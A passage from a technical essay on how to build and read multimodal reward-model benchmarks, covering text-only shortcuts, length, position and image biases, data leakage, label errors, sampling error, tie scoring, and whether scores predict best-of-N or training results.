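To find individual pairs that may contain shortcuts, builders can give several judges only the question and responses, in both orders, and list the pairs on which most judges pick the chosen response each time. They should also list the pairs on which most judges pick the rejected response each time. If the judges all like long responses, and the longer response is the chosen one half of the time, the first list will contain many pairs even though length doesn't predict the labels overall. A first list much longer than the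 second suggests that the benchmark contains shortcuts.

Prompted judges can miss patterns that a trained model would find. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three datasets of preferences about images, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset:

| Dataset | Images in training and testing | Images in training only | No images |
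|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 82.5% | 85.4% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 84.3% | 85.5% |

A model given no images did almost as well as one given all of them. The false details added to POVID's rejected responses are often irrelevant to the question, so the reward model can learn to reject responses that contain irrelevant details.

These patterns didn't carry over well to other datasets. Average accuracy for the models with images fell from 91.4% on held-out pairs from their own dataset to 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Li, Wen and colleagues also split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only reward model got the pair right. The models with images scored an average of 39.5 points lower on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on the pairs it got right, which suggests they had learned many of the same shortcuts.

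A benchmark builder can run a similar test by splitting the pairs into five parts, training a small text-only model on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until each part has been used for testing. Pairs with the same prompt should stay in the same part, because otherwise the model could be tested on prompts it memorized in training.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who developed BaseReward, report results that raise a similar suspicion about MMRB1. A reward model trained only on text preferences from the Olmo-2 dataset got 71.4% of the pairs right, while the best one trained on a multimodal dataset got 69.8%. This doesn't prove that a model can pick the better response from the text alone. Both models started from the same vision-language model and were given the images during the test, and the text data contained many examples about safety and mathematics, which MMRB1 also covers.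 Testing both models without images would settle the question.

### Deleting or reweighting the pairs

ASTERISM removed every question that a model could answer from the text or from one image. It then compared 1,000 removed questions with 1,000 kept ones, measuring what share of the gain from seeing all the images a model could get from just one. When images from other questions replaced the rest, the median share was 0.65 for the removed questions and 0.14 for the kept ones, so the removal worked as intended.

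Deleting the pairs that a text-only judge gets right can go wrong if builders rely on a single judge. Suppose the judge gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right. Deleting all 700 leaves 300 pairs that it always gets wrong, so a rule that picks the response the judge rejects would score 100%. Many of the 700 may also be pairs that require perception but that the judge guessed correctly. Deleting a random 400 of the 700 instead would lower the judge's accuracy to 50%, but only 600 pairs would remain.

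Reweighting avoids this loss. If each of the 700 pairs counts 0.71 times and each of the other 300 counts 1.67 times, the two groups have equal weight and the text-only judge scores 50%. Now compare two reward models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 700 pairs | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy on the other 300 | 45% | 80% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reweighted accuracy | 70% | 80% |

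Model A depends much more on the text, but ordinary accuracy does not show this. The weighted score is about as precise as one from 840 equally weighted pairs. But the 300 pairs probably include more than their share of wrong labels, like the pairs that VL-RewardBench's filter kept. Each of the 300 also has more than twice the weight of any other pair, so builders should recheck them first.

Li, Wen and colleagues argue for reweighting training data because large datasets contain many shortcuts that even people can't see. Their method gives more weight to pairs on which a text-only model fails, and it raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. A benchmark is much smaller, so people can read the suspicious pairs. It makes sense to replace or delete a pair when a reader confirms that the preferred response can be identified from the text alone, and to reweight the rest.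 In the fishing pair, for example, the builders could search the eight original responses for one that commits to a wrong option and use it as the rejected response.

### Length and style

Chan and colleagues compared the lengths of all the chosen responses with the lengths of all the rejected ones. The two distributions are nearly identical, and they conclude that length didn't bias the selection. But identical distributions can hide a strong pattern within pairs:

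| Pair | Words in chosen response | Words in rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 200 |
| 3 | 400 | 300 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 |

Both columns contain the same four lengths, yet the chosen response is longer in three of the four pairs. Builders should therefore also score a rule that always picks the longer response. On 1,375 pairs, an accuracy above 53% or below 47% would be hard to explain by chance. The published HKUST examples don't suggest an obvious pattern, since the longer response is better in the window and fishing pairs but worse in the instrument and water pairs.

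The rule should run separately on each source. Li, Wen and colleagues found that the chosen response was longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs. In an equal mixture of the two, the longer response would be the chosen one 49.7% of the time, so length would appear uninformative. A judge that could recognise the source would still get about 68% by picking the longer response in RLHF-V pairs and the shorter one in POVID pairs. VL-RewardBench draws on both datasets, though its filters may have changed these shares.

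Balancing the lengths of the responses isn't enough to remove shortcuts. When Li, Wen and colleagues cut their test sets until the chosen response was longer exactly as often as the rejected one, the accuracy of their text-only models fell only slightly. Other rules to score include picking the response with more bullet points, the one that names a final option or the one with fewer expressions of doubt. For speech, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* lists loudness, pitch, duration, silence and speaking rate among the possible shortcuts. A program can measure most of these and score a rule based on each, such as always picking the louder clip.

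Builders can also vary style on purpose. RM-Bench, a text-only benchmark that Zhang, Yang and colleagues use, measures accuracy separately on pairs where the better response has the more attractive style, pairs where both responses have the same style, and pairs where the worse response has the more attractive style. A large drop in accuracy from the first group to the third means that the judge relies on style. In a multimodal benchmark, builders could make a wrong answer longer and more confident, as long as someone checks that it is still wrong.

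### Pairs from the same model

If one model usually wins, a judge can do well by recognising its style. Hu and colleagues compared judges on MMRB2 pairs in which both responses came from one model with pairs in which they came from two. In the three generative tasks, every one of the top five judges did worse on same-model pairs:

| Task | Gap for the top five judges | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
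| Image generation | 5.0 to 11.9 points | Qwen3-VL-32B, 59.1% against 71.0% |
| Image editing | 4.5 to 9.9 points | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.7% against 76.6% |
| Mixed text and images | 9.2 to 12.7 points | GPT-5, 69.4% against 82.1% |

Hu and colleagues report the difference as up to 12 points in one place and 5 to 13 in another. They attribute it to same-model pairs being closer in quality, which is plausible, but judges that recognise the better model would produce the same gap. To separate these explanations, builders can score a rule that always picks the response from the model with the higher win rate on other pairs. If judges clearly beat this rule on different-model pairs, they are probably judging the images too. The rule can't choose between two responses from the same model, so builders should publish a separate score for same-model pairs.

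The pattern didn't appear in the reasoning task, where three of the five judges did slightly better on same-model pairs. Hu and colleagues say same-model pairs make up 57.4% of the benchmark, but the accuracies imply about 57% across the three generative tasks and only about a quarter in reasoning.

### A preference for responses with images

In MMRB2's reasoning task, some responses contain only text, while others also include images, such as a sketch drawn on the way to the answer. When a pair had one of each, judges tended to pick the one with images, whether or not it was better:

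| Judge | Better response has images | Better response has only text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 12% | 73 points |
| GPT-5 | 88.2% | 38.9% | 49.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 77% | 41% | 36.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 53% | 27.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 70% | 16 points |

Hu and colleagues report a range of 27.7 to 49.3 points, but this covers only the three judges in the middle of the table. The figures for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro come from the paper's detailed results. Hu and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro's gap as 17.9 points, but that matches only the pairs in which the worse response has a correct answer with bad reasoning. They say that all judges have a strong bias towards images, although Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was about 43% on both kinds of pair.

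These gaps are visible because the benchmark is balanced. The detailed percentages imply that the response with images is better in 144 mixed pairs and the text response in 153. A judge that always picked the response with images would be right on 48% of these pairs. If the better response had images in every mixed pair, the same judge would score 100%, and GPT-4.1 would look stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Builders should therefore include both kinds of pair in similar numbers and report accuracy on each separately, since an average would hide the bias.

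### Position bias

A judge that favours the first or the second response can also score higher than it should. The standard control is to run every pair in both orders, as both Chan and Hu and their colleagues do. How builders then summarise the results also matters.

Chan and colleagues calculate accuracy in each order and divide the difference by the average:

bias = |original − reversed| / ((original + reversed) / 2) × 100

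Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.18% in one order and 81.45% in the other, which gives a bias of 5.6, the highest among the omni-modal judges with all inputs. Qwen-Audio-Chat scored 61.81% in both orders and has a bias of zero. But zero doesn't show that order had no effect. Consider three judges on 100 pairs, with the better response first in half of them:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
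| Right in both orders | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong in both orders | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the first response both times | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Accuracy in the original order | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy in the reversed order | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Bias by the formula | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judge C always picks the first response, which is the better one in 50 of the 100 pairs. Reversing the order makes those 50 answers wrong and the other 50 right, so its accuracy stays the same. Judge B also picks whichever response comes first, but only on 40 pairs, and accuracy doesn't distinguish it from judge A, which picks the same response in both orders.

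The formula detects this kind of bias only if the better response is in one position more often than the other. Chan and colleagues don't say where it was in the original order. They also report that position bias often falls when a modality is missing, and suggest that richer input makes judges more sensitive to order. Bias did fall for all five omni-modal judges without audio, but by their own measure it rose for 10 of the 13 vision-language judges.

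Hu and colleagues count the two verdicts on each pair separately, so a judge that always picks the first response gets 50%. This stops position bias from raising a score, but judges A and B would still tie at 80%. Builders also have to report the share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders, the share where its choice changes with the order, and how often those changes favour the first response. A judge that guesses at random would get about 25% of pairs right in both orders, and one that always picks the first response would get none.

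### Leaked prompts and shared training data

A reward model's training data may also include pairs from the benchmark. All the HKUST prompts come from public question sets, so a model may have learned the correct answers along with the questions. Builders can search known training data for the same questions and for matching images or recordings, including cropped and compressed copies. If the training data isn't public, builders can write new questions of the same type and compare accuracy. A much lower score on the new questions may mean that the model learned the original answers in training, provided that people find both sets equally difficult.

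Leaks can also affect the tests that builders use to validate a benchmark. Hu and colleagues checked whether judges with higher MMRB2 scores were better at best-of-N selection. One of the tasks was ISG-Bench, which is also a source of MMRB2 prompts, so they excluded its pairs from the MMRB2 scores for that comparison. Chan and colleagues ran a similar test on OmniBench, one of their own sources. They could repeat it with scores from only the 1,094 pairs from their other three sources.

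Overlap with preference training data is harder to rule out, because a reward model can benefit from training on data from the same source without having seen any of the test pairs. RLAIF-V is both a training dataset and one of the sources of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on RLAIF-V alone, it got 92.4% of the hallucination pairs right but only 55.4% of the reasoning pairs. The model may have seen some of the test pairs, learned how RLAIF-V's rejected responses differ from its chosen ones, or become better at spotting hallucinations.

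The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Training on another dataset, MMPR, raised the hallucination score even higher, to 95.5%, so shared RLAIF-V pairs are the whole explanation only if MMPR contains some of them too. In the POVID experiment, a reward model trained without images got 99.5% of held-out pairs right, which shows how much a shared method of construction can help. Removing exact duplicates therefore would not have made the test fair.

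Builders can ask developers which preference datasets they trained on, then publish a separate score for each source of pairs. If a reward model does much better on sources it trained on than on similar pairs from elsewhere, only its score on the pairs from elsewhere is a fair measure of its ability. Builders can also keep some pairs private, with prompts and responses collected by a different method, and compare the results with those on the public set.

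## Reading the scores: label errors, sample size and use in practice

A benchmark score depends on the reward model's quality, but also on how many labels are wrong, which pairs happen to be in the set and how the benchmark counts ties. Any of the last three can change a score by more than the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

### How wrong labels change a score

Let a be the share of pairs on which a judge picks the truly better response, and let e be the label error rate, which builders can estimate with a blind audit. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the label errors, it gets credit when it is right about a correctly labelled pair and when it is wrong about a mislabelled one:

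observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a label error rate e of 5%, a perfect judge scores 95%, a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and one that guesses still scores 50%. The gap between any two judges is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 9. Solving for the true accuracy a gives (observed − e) / (1 − 2e), which turns an observed 75% into 77.8%. Errors of this kind make good judges look worse and more alike, but on average they don't change the ranking.

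Errors that a judge shares with the labellers can change it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong:

| | Perfect judge | Judge that shares errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 950 correctly labelled pairs | 950 | 930 |
| Agrees with the wrong label on the other 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Observed accuracy | 95% | 97% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 94% |

The judge that shares the labelling panel's errors is six points less accurate than the other judge but scores two points higher on the benchmark. This could happen when a judge comes from the same model family as the panel.

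A judge's true accuracy is always within e of its observed accuracy, whichever label errors it repeats. The true gap between two judges can differ from the observed gap by as much as 2e, but only if one judge repeats every label error and the other repeats none. A score clearly above 1 − e is a warning sign, because a judge can reach it only by agreeing with wrong labels.

The formula can also give a rough estimate of how many labels were wrong in an older benchmark. *RubricRM* (2026), which introduces reward models for generated and edited images, reports 74.1% for its 9-billion-parameter model on GenAI-Bench and 84.5% on GenAI-Bench-Verified. The name suggests that somebody checked the labels in the second set. If both sets contain the same pairs and the corrected labels are all right, independent errors in 15% of the original labels would explain the gap. The score would also rise if the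 second set left out hard or disputed pairs, so the real error rate may be lower.

Label errors matter most when judges score near the maximum. On the word-sense benchmark that Philippov and colleagues corrected, the best model scored 95.6%, and paired tests couldn't separate the top three model families. If 1% of the remaining labels were wrong and the model was right on those items, they would account for nearly a quarter of its apparent mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro misses about 24% of the pairs in MMRB2, so the same share of wrong labels would account for about 4% of its mistakes.

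### The human ceiling

Hu and colleagues compare the judges' scores on MMRB2 with a figure of more than 90% for humans. This figure seems to refer to agreement between the annotators who made the labels, which was 95.6% on the pairs that passed the filters. Hu and colleagues don't describe a separate group of people who took the test.

The 95.6% figure isn't comparable with a judge's accuracy, because judges are scored against the majority label and the 95.6% is probably how often two annotators agreed with each other. If so, each annotator matched the majority label on about 98% of pairs, but their own votes helped decide that label.

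A new annotator would probably score lower. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that annotators are independently right on 85% of pairs and the builder keeps only the unanimous ones. The original three match the labels on every remaining pair, but a fourth, equally skilled annotator would match only 85%. Real annotators find some pairs easier than others, and the filters tend to keep the easier ones, so a new annotator would do somewhat better than 85%.

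The size of the gap between people and models is therefore uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro averages 75.2% on the three generative tasks, which would put it about 20 points behind a new annotator who scored 95% but only about 10 points behind one who scored 85%. The reasoning task has no comparable human figure because all three annotators had to approve each chosen response, which guarantees that they agree with the labels.

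A reward model could score higher than individual people without sharing any of their errors. If the builder keeps every pair and labels each one by the majority vote of three such annotators, 94% of the labels are right. A new annotator would match 81% of the labels, and a perfect judge would match 94%.

Builders can measure the human score directly by asking people who had no part in the labelling to judge a random sample of the pairs. These people should see the same material and choose between the same answers as the model judges do.

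### Sampling error

A different 1,000 pairs from the same sources would give a slightly different score. The simple textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for rare label errors but works well enough for a judge that scores 75%:

| Set of pairs | Number of pairs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| MMMG prompts in MMRB2 | 28 | 16.0 points |
| Edits of text within images in MMRB2 | 114 | 7.9 points |
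| One MMRB2 task | 1,000 | 2.7 points |
| HKUST Omni-RewardBench | 1,375 | 2.3 points |
| All of MMRB2 | 4,000 | 1.3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs, but adding pairs doesn't reduce the effect of label errors. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a benchmark with a million pairs would still give a biased estimate of a model's accuracy, despite its very small margin of error.

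The formula assumes that each result adds new information. Hu and colleagues treat a judge's verdicts in the two orders as independent data points, which they say improves the statistics by increasing the sample size. But a judge that understands a pair will usually get it right in both orders. Counting the verdicts on 1,000 pairs as 2,000 independent results gives a margin of 1.9 points at 75% accuracy. If the judge always picks the same response in both orders, the second run adds no information and the margin is still 2.7 points.

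The correct calculation gives each pair a score of 1 if the judge is right in both orders, ½ if it is right in one and 0 if it is right in neither. The margin then depends on how much these 1,000 scores vary. If the judge is right in both orders on 70% of pairs, in one on 10% and in neither on 20%, its accuracy is 75% and its margin is 2.5 points.

Several labels for one pair cause the same problem. The CASIA benchmark has 509 labels for generated images, but they probably come from only about 70 pairs, each judged by annotators on several criteria. At 60% accuracy, 509 independent labels would have a margin of error of 4.3 points, while 70 would have a margin of 11.5. The real margin lies between the two, depending on how often a judge that misjudges a pair on one criterion also misjudges it on the others. Builders can estimate it by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole pairs, with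 all their labels, and measuring how much the score changes.

### Comparing two judges on the same pairs

Two judges with overlapping margins of error may still differ clearly, because they judged the same pairs. Which judge is better depends only on the pairs that exactly one of them gets right.

Let b be the number of pairs that only judge A gets right and c the number that only judge B gets right. A's lead is (b − c)/n, and its margin of error is:

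1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that A gets 750 of 1,000 pairs right and B gets 720:

| | They make similar mistakes | They make different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 60 pairs | 165 pairs |
| Only B is right | 30 pairs | 135 pairs |
| A's lead | 3 points | 3 points |
| 95% interval for the lead | 1.1 to 4.9 points | −0.4 to 6.4 points |

The lead is clear in the first case but could be chance in the second. The overall scores are the same in both, so readers can't tell them apart unless the builders publish each judge's verdict on each pair.

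Some comparisons in MMRB2 are easy to assess. On image editing, Gemini 3 Pro scores 74.9% and GPT-5 scores 73.8%, a lead of 11 pairs out of 1,000. That lead would be clear only if the two judges disagreed on fewer than about 31 pairs, which is unlikely when each gets about a quarter of them wrong. On reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro leads by 9.3 points. Even if the two judges' mistakes were unrelated, the margin of error would be only about 3.8 points, so the lead is real as measured by these labels.

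Hu and colleagues also tested whether judges improve when they answer each question nine times and the majority answer counts. They used 300 pairs from each task. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, rising from 71.3% to 72.5%, or about 14 more correct pairs out of 1,200. That gain would be distinguishable from chance only if voting changed whether the judge was correct on fewer than about 54 pairs. This is possible because the same judge answers each time, but the averages don't show how many pairs changed.

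Detecting a small gap between two models can require a much larger benchmark. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained small scoring heads on Qwen3-VL models without any human preference labels. Their largest model beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, or 3.6 standard errors. (A 95% margin is about two standard errors.) On the reasoning part of MMRB2, they calculate that telling the two models apart would take 3.5 times as many pairs as the benchmark has, and on MMRB1 it would take 13 times as many. They took GPT-4o's scores from the benchmark papers, so they probably couldn't compare the two models' verdicts pair by pair. That comparison might have needed fewer pairs.

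Long leaderboards also produce apparent winners by chance. MMRB2's main results cover 15 judges, which form 105 pairs. If all 15 were equally good, about five pairs would still show a significant difference at the usual 5% level.

### How ties count

If a judge gives two responses the same score, the benchmark can count the tie as wrong, give half a point for it or leave the pair out. The choice can decide which of two judges looks better:

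| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55% | 65% |
| Tied | 30% | 0% |
| Wrong | 15% | 35% |
| Accuracy if ties count as wrong | 55% | 65% |
| Accuracy if ties get half a point | 70% | 65% |
| Accuracy if ties are left out | 79% | 65% |

Chan and colleagues count ties as wrong, which can push scores far below 50%. Uio2-Large scores 42% when it compares two responses and 15% when it rates them separately. Some models score higher when they rate responses separately. InternVL3-2B, for example, rises from 44% to 67% and gains ten places in its group. Chan and colleagues use these changes in rank to measure how consistent a model is across the two methods. But a model can also lose places because it uses only two or three points of the scale and produces many ties.

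The best rule for scoring ties depends on how developers will use the reward model. In best-of-N selection, software can break ties at random, so a tie is worth half a point on average. In reinforcement learning, equal rewards favour neither response, while a wrong ranking trains the model towards the worse one. Counting ties as wrong hides this difference. Publishing the shares of right, tied and wrong pairs lets readers apply the rule that suits them.

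A tie can also be the right answer. The CASIA benchmark includes pairs that annotators considered equal, and Jin and colleagues report results with and without these pairs. Random guessing scores 33% with ties, because there are three possible verdicts, and 50% without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Jin and colleagues call the strongest commercial model, scores 66.5% with ties and 76.7% without.

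That ranking depends on which tasks the average includes. GPT-4o's average covers all nine tasks, for which Jin and colleagues used an audio version of the model on the two audio tasks. Claude's average leaves those two tasks out, and GPT-4o scored only 44.5% on one of them. Averaging the same seven tasks for every model gives a different result:

| Model | Published average, with ties | Same seven tasks, with ties | Same seven tasks, without ties |
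|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.6% (nine tasks) | 67.8% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5% (seven tasks) | 66.5% | 76.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 65.1% (seven tasks) | 65.1% | 75.3% |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 65.4% (nine tasks) | 64.8% | 74.5% |

GPT-4o leads when ties are included, and Claude leads narrowly when they are excluded. Excluding ties also moves Omni-RewardModel-BT, which Jin and colleagues trained, from just above Gemma-3 27B to just below it.

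Omni-RewardModel-BT also has an advantage when the results include ties. It gives each response a numerical score, and two scores are almost never equal, so it needs a threshold for how small a difference counts as a tie. Jin and colleagues follow earlier work and use the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the test itself, whereas the model judges decide on ties without seeing any labels. Choosing the threshold on separate pairs and fixing it before the test would make the comparison fairer.

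MMRB2's generative tasks contain no ties because the filters removed them, so a judge that answers "tie" on a pair from these tasks is always wrong.

### The latest scores on MMRB2

In an earlier abstract, Hu and colleagues named GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the top judges on MMRB2, with scores of 66% to 75%. The January 2026 version of the paper adds Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 74% to 80% depending on the task. Specialised reward models have since caught up with it on some tasks. *SpatialReward* (2026) introduces an image-editing model that reasons explicitly about where things are in a picture, and *RubricRM* reports higher scores for two models that write criteria for each prompt before judging.

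| Judge | Images | Editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | Hu and colleagues, January 2026 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | Hu and colleagues, January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | Hu and colleagues, January 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | Hu and colleagues, January 2026 |
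| SpatialReward | – | 66.1% | – | – | *SpatialReward*, February 2026 |
| RubricRM-Gen-9B | 72.0% | – | – | – | *RubricRM*, August 2026 |
| RubricRM-Edit-9B | – | 75.4% | – | – | *RubricRM*, August 2026 |

RubricRM-Edit-9B is half a point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on editing, or five pairs in 1,000, so the two are effectively level, which is a strong result for a model with 9 billion parameters. On generated images, Gemini 3 Pro is 2.4 points ahead of RubricRM-Gen-9B, and whether that lead is clear depends on how many pairs only one of the two models gets right. The general models in the table are no longer their developers' newest, so these scores don't show how well the best judges do now.

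Different papers may also score models by different rules. Hu and colleagues show a judge both responses together. *CheckDistill* (2026), another study of reward models for editing, has most models score each edited image separately and then compares the scores. It also specifies that the overall score weights single-image and multi-image edits by the number of pairs in each group. The weighting matters because only 178 of the 1,000 editing pairs involve several images. SpatialReward scores 60.8% on those, which implies about 67.3% on the rest if its overall score of 66.1% is a weighted average. Weighting the two groups equally would lower its overall score to 64.0%.

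Even one paper can contain two different scores for the same judge on the same task. Hu and colleagues' main results give Qwen3-VL-235B 69.0% on mixed text and images and 64.8% on editing, but their breakdown by source gives 66.7% and 66.0%. These differences are as large as many of the gaps between models.

### Whether scores predict best-of-N results

A benchmark is more useful if its scores predict how well reward models do in practice. In their best-of-N test, Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between HKUST benchmark scores and the resulting accuracy on OmniBench, and 0.72 for DailyOmni, another question set. The higher correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because about a fifth of the benchmark's prompts came from OmniBench.

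The paper's text doesn't state how many reward models the correlations include, and a correlation across few models is very imprecise. One can calculate the 95% interval for a correlation r across n models by converting r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting both ends back. For r = 0.72 and six models, z is 0.91 and its range is −0.22 to 2.04, which converts back to an interval of −0.22 to 0.97 for r.

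| Number of reward models | Interval for r = 0.72 | Interval for r = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.22 to 0.97 | 0.54 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.17 to 0.93 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.41 to 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.98 |

With six models, a correlation of 0.72 would be compatible with no relationship. Chan and colleagues also found that the correlation on OmniBench stayed stable as the number of candidate answers changed. This is reassuring, but it doesn't increase the number of models.

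The reward models were deliberately chosen from different parts of the ranking. This makes a high correlation easier to get, because a very poor reward model will usually do worse than a very good one. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a model two points higher on the leaderboard will choose better answers.

Hu and colleagues ran a broader test with seven judges. For each of four tasks, a stronger and a weaker model generated eight responses per prompt, and each judge picked a winner through a knockout tournament. The correlation between the judges' MMRB2 scores and the quality of the winners they picked was above 0.8 for all eight combinations of task and model. With seven judges, a single correlation of 0.8 has a confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.97. Eight consistent results are more convincing than one, but they aren't independent because all eight use the same judges.

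Good judges also made a large practical difference. When GPT-5 chose the winning outputs, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a set of visual reasoning problems, rose from 32% to 45%, and FLUX's score on image prompts from GenAI-Bench rose from 73% to 79%. However, models may also have scored some of those outputs. Hu and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges because researchers often use them as evaluators. If an evaluator and a judge share preferences, the evaluator will rate the judge's choices higher than people would.

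Li, Fan and colleagues report a similar result from earlier work on VL-RewardBench, where model judges' scores had a correlation above 0.9 with their best-of-N accuracy on MMMU-Pro. But some of VL-RewardBench's prompts also come from MMMU-Pro.

In Li, Fan and colleagues' own experiments, by contrast, a scoring head's rank on the benchmark didn't predict, positively or negatively, its rank at choosing among model responses. They trained the heads to prefer a real caption over an altered copy, such as one in which a red fence becomes blue. The heads then chose among 16 responses from Qwen3-VL models on 2,500 prompts, which covered captions, mathematics and other questions about images.

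They also trained two heads on different halves of the altered captions. The heads tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. They trained another head on the response model's own mistakes, labelled by automatic checks. It reduced hallucination in captions by 5.1 points on CHAIR, which measures how often captions mention objects that aren't in the picture, but it scored lower than the earlier head on every reward benchmark.

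These findings don't necessarily contradict the high correlations. Hu and colleagues compared judges whose average scores ranged over many points, while most changes that Li, Fan and colleagues made in training their heads moved the benchmark score by 1.4 points or less, which could easily be noise. One of their heads that scored only 36% on MMRB1 did choose captions with more hallucinations in every test. Benchmark scores therefore seem useful for identifying poor reward models, but much less reliable for choosing between good ones.

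A specialised head may also be better for one job but worse on average. A developer who wants a captioning system to produce fewer false details needs a reward model that recognises the false details in that system's captions. A benchmark built from other systems' responses to other questions can easily miss this ability.

Pairwise accuracy can also hide a rare fault that matters a great deal when a reward model picks the best of many responses. Suppose that 2% of responses have a flaw that makes the model give them the highest score. Only about 4% of random pairs contain such a response, so the flaw lowers the model's accuracy by about four points. But the chance that a flawed response wins is 28% with 16 candidates and 73% with 64.

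Developers can test for this by collecting responses from the system they plan to improve, letting the reward model choose among them and having people rate the responses it picks. Simple baselines help interpret the result. Li, Fan and colleagues compared their heads with random choice, the best possible choice and several other methods that need no training. In some tests, a head beat a majority vote among the candidates by 7 to 11 points, but a judge based on the probability the original model assigned to each response did just as well.

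### Whether scores predict training results

There is much less evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning. The tests by Chan et al. and Hu et al. covered only selection among finished responses.

Papers on new reward models often report benchmark gains without clarifying this link. In *Scaling Generative Multimodal Reward Modeling via Multi-Stage Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the reward model itself, mostly on text preferences. Its accuracy rose from 66.6% to 75.9% on VL-RewardBench and from 76.2% to 80.5% on MMRB1. These results show that the reward model got better at matching labels, but not whether training on its rewards would improve another model more.

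SpatialReward is designed to provide rewards while an image editor trains. Even if an editor improves with it, testing whether a reward model's accuracy predicts improvement requires several reward models with different accuracies, each used in the same training procedure.

Li, Fan and colleagues also trained the response model with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using preference pairs, without a separate reward model. One round of training on pairs of the model's own responses reduced hallucination by 3 to 6 CHAIR points without making its answers to questions worse. This suggests that labels on a model's own mistakes are useful for training, but the experiment doesn't test whether a higher benchmark score leads to better results.

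The link may also be weaker than in best-of-N selection, because accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, while reinforcement learning generally updates the model more strongly when the gap is larger. Suppose two reward models each rank eight of ten pairs correctly, with a gap of 1 point each time. One misranks the other two pairs by half a point each, and the other misranks them by 5 points each. The gaps add up to 7 points in favour of the better responses for the first model, and 2 points in favour of the worse ones for the second. Both models have 80% accuracy, so accuracy alone would not reveal this difference. Some training algorithms reduce the problem by rescaling the rewards.

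Reinforcement learning can also make rare faults common. In best-of-N selection, the share of flawed responses among the candidates stays at 2%. But if the reward model gives those responses the highest scores during reinforcement learning, the model being trained learns to produce more of them. The benchmark's pairs then no longer resemble the responses the reward model has to score.

A direct test would be to take ten or more reward models and train a copy of the same model with each. Researchers would repeat each run with different random seeds and have people compare the results without knowing which reward model each copy used. Some of the reward models should have similar scores, since developers usually choose between those. With only ten reward models, the interval for the correlation would still be wide, as the table of correlations shows.

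A check that takes less work is to run best-of-N selection with 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates and have people rate the winners at each size. The reward model's scores for the winners will rise as the number of candidates grows. If people's ratings stop rising or start to fall, the reward model is giving high scores to something that people don't value, and training would probably reinforce it.
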